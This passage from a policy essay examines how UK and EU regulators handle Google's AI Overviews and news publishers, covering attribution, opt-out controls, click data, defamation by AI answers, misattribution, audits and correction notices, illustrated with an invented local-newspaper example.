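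Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit the pages it uses clearly and accurately, and must give readers a clear way to reach them. Many publishers wanted a stricter standard, such as "prominent" credit. The final wording lets Google weigh credit against the user's experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources. The CMA also dropped a reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, because it is hard to tell which sources do. The remaining requirement is to credit the page Google used, so in the Millbrook case a correct link to the national site would probably satisfy the order, and the *Courier* would still get no credit.

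Google must also tell publishers how often their links appear in AI features and how often people click them, separately from ordinary search. It must also label referrals, so that publishers can tell whether a visit came from an AI feature. The CMA preferred labels to a quality score calculated by Google, since publishers would trust their own measurements more. The *Courier* could use the labels to check whether people who arrive from an overview subscribe as often as other visitors.

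Most of these duties took effect on December 3, 2026. Google has until early March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in search.

Many publishers had asked for a simpler remedy, a separate Google crawler for AI that they could block as they block OpenAI's. A site's records would show that crawler's visits, whereas a setting requires the publisher to trust Google. The CMA replied that Google could still pass pages between its own systems, so someone would have to monitor it either way. It judged the two remedies about equally effective and the separate crawler much more expensive. That reasoning seems right, but it means the setting will protect publishers only if Google is monitored well.

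A second order, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed two weeks later. It requires Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. Google must explain how it ranks, give notice of important changes, and let publishers raise concerns about those changes and about "manual actions", the penalties that its staff impose on individual sites. This partly addresses the worry about hidden favouritism, but an objective criterion can still be bad for local news. A formula that favours sites with many links from other sites applies equally to everyone, yet it would rank the national site above the *Courier* nearly every time.

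Both orders bind only Google. The duties on credit and data have no British equivalent for ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity.

### What Google has delivered

Publishers could previously keep text out of overviews with an instruction called nosnippet, but it also removed the snippets from their ordinary results (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). Google began testing a separate setting on the day of the order. By August 31 it had made the setting available to all websites worldwide, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

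The data took longer to arrive. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* noted in June that the new reports included impressions (how often a link appeared) but apparently not clicks. On November 2, a month before the deadline, Google still had nothing to announce (Southern (2026), *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). It began releasing clicks and click-through rates on December 1, two days before the deadline (Schwartz (2026), *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). Google groups the searches into topics and says it can't show individual ones for privacy reasons.

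Google also reported that, among sites that appear in its AI features every day, half have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether AI answers reduce publishers' visits. Suppose the *Courier*'s links appear 20,000 times in Search overall and get 600 clicks, a rate of 3%. They appear 1,000 times in AI features and get 40 clicks, a rate of 4%. But those 1,000 searches may be full questions on which the paper ranks first, and they might have brought 80 clicks without an AI answer on the page. The paper would then have lost 40 visits despite its higher click-through rate in AI features.

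In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, the publishing consultant Wilson-Beales (2026) compared Google's statistic with figures for websites he had access to and found that it didn't hold for most of them. AI impressions in Search rose on every site between the two periods he compared, while click-through rates fell on most. He warns that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web. He also notes that some overviews contain a Top Stories box, a row of headlines like those on an ordinary results page, and that Google doesn't say whether its AI report counts clicks on them. This could matter a great deal for news publishers, because including those clicks could make the overviews look more beneficial to them than they are.

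The report also combines the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers had asked for separate figures, but Google argued that these would mislead because people now move so freely between the two, and the CMA didn't require them. If the *Courier*'s clicks fall next spring, its editor won't be able to tell whether the overviews became more complete or readers moved to AI Mode.

### Why the opt-out may go unused

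A site that opts out of Google's AI features gets no visits from them, as Google states, but the AI overview still appears if Google has another report to draw on. The site then loses its link in the overview and is still harmed by having the overview above its ordinary search result.

An invented example shows when opting out would bring a newspaper more visits. Each month, searches that bring up an overview send the *Courier* 2,000 visits, 500 through links in the overview and 1,500 through the ordinary results below. The *Courier* then opts out of overviews. If Google has another source, the overview stays, and perhaps half of the 500 visitors who used those links scroll down and find the *Courier* anyway, leaving it with 1,750 visits. If Google has no other source and shows no overview, the same searches would bring about 3,200 visits, based on the 38% loss that Agarwal and Sen measured.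 On these figures, opting out raises the *Courier*'s expected visits only if the chance that the overview disappears is above roughly 17%.

The chance is close to zero for most stories, because other outlets have them too, but with an exclusive it may be high for a few hours. So the page-by-page control due in March should be worth more to a small paper than the site-wide setting. The *Courier* could withhold the inspection report story and leave the school sports results open.

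Publisher controls work only if they take effect quickly. A news agency can rewrite a scoop within minutes, so a control that takes a day to work would be almost useless for news. Several organisations asked the CMA to require a fast-acting control, which Google called disproportionate. The CMA settled for requiring controls that are "effective and efficient" and will discuss the details with Google.

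Publishers may also fear losing their place in the Top Stories box inside overviews if they opt out. Wilson-Beales mentions reports that this could happen, though Google hasn't confirmed them. The CMA's ban on displaying these publishers differently applies to results outside the AI features. A Top Stories box inside an overview is arguably part of those features, so the ban might not protect the placement that newspapers value most.

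A publisher also can't opt out of AI Mode and keep its links in AI Overviews, where many readers will see them, because the CMA decided that separate switches would make the controls too complicated. Publishers are included unless they opt out. Some wanted Google to ask permission first, which would have put the burden of acting on Google instead of on thousands of small papers that may never open the settings page.

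Some publishers can't use the opt-out because they have agreed not to. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported in July that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing. A newspaper may get a fair price for such a deal, but each large paper that signs one gives Google another source that can't refuse. This weakens other publishers' threat to opt out, much as the private $6,000 payment to the national site did.

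These contracts could also make it harder for the CMA to assess its own rule. It plans to monitor how many publishers use the controls, and it will treat deals with Google as a possible sign that publishers have gained bargaining power. A deal that forbids opting out would count as a sign of success while reducing use of the controls. Low use would be hard to interpret even without such deals, because the figures wouldn't distinguish publishers that like AI Overviews from those that can't afford to leave.

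### The European investigation

The European Commission has been investigating much the same conduct since December 2025, but its question is wider. It is examining whether Google abused its position by using publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and by letting them refuse only if they gave up their place in search. In September 2026 the Commission asked about the opt-out, and in October French publishers filed a complaint.

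Google can cite its worldwide setting in response to the complaint that publishers can't refuse, though the doubts about Top Stories and AI Mode apply in Europe too. The setting doesn't resolve the complaint about payment, because a publisher that can refuse only at a loss has not clearly agreed to supply its work for free. Publishers made the same argument to the CMA when they asked it to move straight to fair terms. The CMA replied that it would monitor what the controls achieve and bring forward further measures if necessary. Waiting would produce evidence, but a local paper may not be able to hold out for several years while two authorities gather it.

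### People an answer gets wrong

Publishers can at least withdraw. A person whom an answer describes falsely has nothing to withdraw and may never see the answer.

Suppose a Google AI overview states that Millbrook's chief engineer hid the inspection report, when the *Courier* wrote only that the council took five months to act. An ordinary search engine could say that it only linked to other people's pages, and European courts have generally held it responsible for a linked page only after somebody reported the problem. That defence fits an AI answer badly because the false sentence may not appear on any linked page. The engineer can't ask the *Courier* to correct something it never wrote, which leaves only Google to hold responsible.

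A Munich court has ruled that Google is responsible for false claims in AI Overviews. This ruling is easier to defend for overviews than it would be for almost any other AI product, because Google writes the text, puts it at the top of the page and shows it to people who may not have wanted an AI answer. Google therefore can't easily argue that users accepted the risk.

American law has been less helpful to people in the engineer's position. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because OpenAI had warned that its answers could be wrong, and because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. A company can easily put a warning at the bottom of the screen, but that doesn't help the person described if the next reader ignores it.

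Winning a case may not fix the answer either. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot said the German court reporter Martin Bernklau had committed crimes he had covered, apparently because his name appeared so often beside them. The false answers reportedly disappeared after he complained, then returned within days. A company can block answers about a name fairly easily, but it may have no reliable way to change what a model has learned about the person. Blocking everything about a reporter, or about the engineer, also removes the true information.

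Liability could also lead AI companies to remove accurate news from their answers. The *Courier* would defend an accurate story about the council because the story is its own work and its reputation depends on it. A company that answers billions of questions doesn't have the same reason to defend one sentence about Millbrook. If the council's lawyer complains, the company's easiest response is to remove the delay from its answer, whether or not the report was true. A good rule would therefore make the company correct claims that its cited sources don't support, but protect it when it accurately repeats a newspaper's report and names the newspaper. The engineer could then take a dispute about the reporting itself to the *Courier*, which can investigate it.

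### Misquoted newsrooms and misled readers

Gemini cited CBC for causes of the Los Angeles fires that Gemini had found elsewhere. Under the new order in Britain, CBC would have had few options. Several organisations asked the CMA to require a way for publishers to complain and get corrections when Google misattributes their work. The CMA refused, reasoning that Google's index covers several billion websites and that acting on complaints from even a modest share of them would be more onerous than necessary. It pointed to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI answers, but admitted that publishers can't see what Google does with the feedback. A publisher that is still unhappy can withdraw the affected page.

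Withdrawing from an answer engine is a poor remedy for a publisher that has been misquoted. The newsroom loses a link, and withdrawal does nothing for people who have already read the error. It may not stop the error either, since the engine can repeat the same claim from another site.

The argument from scale isn't convincing either, because Google already handles copyright complaints about billions of links. Misattribution is harder to judge because the answer may have changed by the time anyone checks it, but the complainant could supply a screenshot, the question and the page that Google misrepresented. The CMA could also have limited the process to serious errors, or required it only for a trial period at first.

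The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* retains a modest duty for Google to explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution, how it monitors accuracy and how it selects the content it credits. Knowing how to flag an error is useful, but this duty doesn't oblige Google to read the complaint, reply by a certain date or give reasons. The fair ranking order does let publishers raise concerns effectively, but only about penalties and changes in ranking, not misquotations.

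Misled readers have even less recourse. A resident who believes the *Courier* misled her can complain to the editor, and to a press regulator if the paper belongs to one, but for a Copilot answer she has little more than a feedback button. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to some AI search services, but it deals with illegal material and harm to children, so it doesn't cover an ordinary factual mistake about a bridge. A single wrong answer rarely causes enough damage to justify a lawsuit.

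### Labels, principles and lists of deals

IPPR, the think tank behind the British citation test, has proposed standard labels for AI news. They would show what an answer drew on, such as professional journalism or peer-reviewed research, much as food packaging lists ingredients. Labels would be cheap, and a common format would let readers compare products.

The weakness of these labels is that credible sources don't guarantee a good answer, as Xu and colleagues' results showed. The Millbrook answer could leave out the five-month delay and still carry an excellent label, listing one national news site and one public authority. A reader might then trust the answer more than she should.

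A better label would give readers information that could change what they do next. It could give the date of the oldest source, which would have exposed Copilot's use of a 2006 article on bird flu. It could also name the outlet that first reported the story, when the engine can tell, and warn that "the local newspaper's report was not available". This warning would also reduce the effect of publishers leaving, since readers would at least know that a reliable source was missing.

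The European Broadcasting Union and the newspaper association WAN-IFRA take a different approach in principles they published in 2025. They want AI companies to use news only with the publisher's permission, recognise its value fairly, make the original source visible, draw on a range of outlets, and work with newsrooms on standards. Asking permission first would help papers that never open a settings page. But it also makes it harder to draw on a range of outlets, because a company that needs permission from every outlet will tend to sign only a few large ones. The principles are also voluntary, whereas Google must obey the CMA.

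Disclosing how an engine selects sources could help bad actors game it. Google raised this concern with the CMA about detailed information, and it is a reasonable one, since the Pravda network has succeeded in getting its pages into chatbots' answers. The CMA lets Google leave out commercial information whose release might significantly harm its legitimate interests, provided Google tells the CMA it has done so. This seems a fair compromise for ranking formulas.

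The risk of helping propagandists is a weak excuse for hiding deals. A public list of the publishers an AI company pays, with the date each contract took effect and whether it affects placement, would give propagandists nothing to exploit. Researchers need those dates to tell whether an answer engine favours the publishers it pays or cites them more because it has access to their articles. Readers who keep seeing *Die Welt* in ChatGPT could find out that its owner has a contract with OpenAI. Prices could stay private. Of the proposals here, this one perhaps offers the most benefit relative to its drawbacks.

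### Outside auditors

Several publishers asked the CMA to require an independent audit of how Google's systems behaved before the order took effect. Google called an outside audit inefficient and disproportionate, and the CMA decided not to require one. It relies instead on Google's own plan and compliance reports, which are due every six months in the first year and annually after that if there are no problems. Google should publish a summary. If something looks wrong, the CMA can demand information or commission an expert report.

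The decision saves money but gives up the baseline needed to measure the order's effect. An auditor would need roughly 2,000 answers from before the deadline and 2,000 from after it to tell whether the order had reduced serious misrepresentation of publishers' reporting from 15% of answers, the rate in the European Broadcasting Union's study, to 12%. Nobody can now collect the earlier set. Outsiders such as Xu and colleagues have saved some older answers, but for other purposes.

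The CMA also removed a draft expectation that Google would publish measures of how factual its answers are. Google had argued that publishing them would give competitors sensitive information. The CMA accepted that publishing figures for only one company would be unfair because readers couldn't compare them with other companies' figures. That is a sensible reason not to single Google out, but it is a better argument for a common test of all the large answer engines than for no test at all.

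Outside researchers also need access to the answers that real users receive. A company could let accredited auditors examine a random sample of news conversations with names removed, or run the auditors' analysis itself and release only the totals. The first method makes it easier to find unexpected faults, but the second better protects users, who reveal a lot in conversation even without their names. Starting with totals would be reasonable if the auditors choose what to count, since a company is unlikely to count omissions such as an answer that leaves out a council's delay.

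### Corrections that reach people

Chatbots often save conversations, so a company that learns of a serious error could search past answers for the same claim and add a note to the conversations that contain it.

Suppose 5,000 Millbrook residents ask about the bridge, 1,000 of them read that the engineer hid the report, and 70% of both those who read the claim and those who didn't have saved conversations. Correction notes could reach 700 of the people who read the false claim. The software that looks for the claim will also flag some answers that don't contain it. If it does this to 2% of the other 2,800 saved answers, 56 people will get a correction to something they never read, and some of them will learn of the accusation for the first time. That is acceptable when the false claim damages a named person, sends voters to the wrong place or makes an unsafe bridge sound safe, but not for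 every wrong date.

The duty suits AI Overviews less well because, to notify people individually, Google would have to keep a record of which answer each person saw, and many people search without signing in. Google could instead show the correction for a few weeks above any new overview on the same subject. Either kind of company could also keep a public list of serious errors, with the original wording, for critics to read and quote.

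A duty to correct errors wouldn't help with what the Millbrook answer left out, though, because a company can't correct a statement that was true. Omissions are therefore the strongest argument for audits.

The measures, in force and proposed, compare as follows.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Whom it helps most | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out without downranking | Publishers had to accept AI use to stay in search | Publishers with exclusive reporting | Readers lose some reliable sources |
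| Control over single pages | Refusal is all or nothing | Small papers with occasional scoops | Google pays for the engineering; answers have more gaps |
| Permission before use | Inclusion is the default | Papers with no staff to manage settings | New AI companies struggle to get enough sources |
| Clear attribution | Answers hide or confuse their sources | Readers and the owner of the page used | Slightly longer answers |
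| Click and referral data | Publishers can't judge what AI features are worth | Publishers with analysts | Google reveals some commercial information |
| Fair ranking rules | Hidden favouritism and sudden changes | Publishers without deals | Google has less freedom to experiment |
| Liability for false claims | People described falsely have no remedy | People written about | Companies may delete true reports as well |
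| Complaint route with deadlines | Newsrooms can't get misquotations fixed | Publishers named in answers | Companies must handle weak complaints too |
| Standard source labels | Readers can't see what an answer drew on | Readers who want to check | Good labels may inspire too much trust |
| Public list of deals | Readers can't see who is paying whom | Readers, researchers and unlicensed publishers | AI companies and partners lose some secrecy |
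| Outside audits | One answer can't reveal a pattern of omission | The public | Company time and some risk to users' privacy |
| Correction notices | People go on believing a false answer | Misled readers and people written about | Some people receive mistaken notices |
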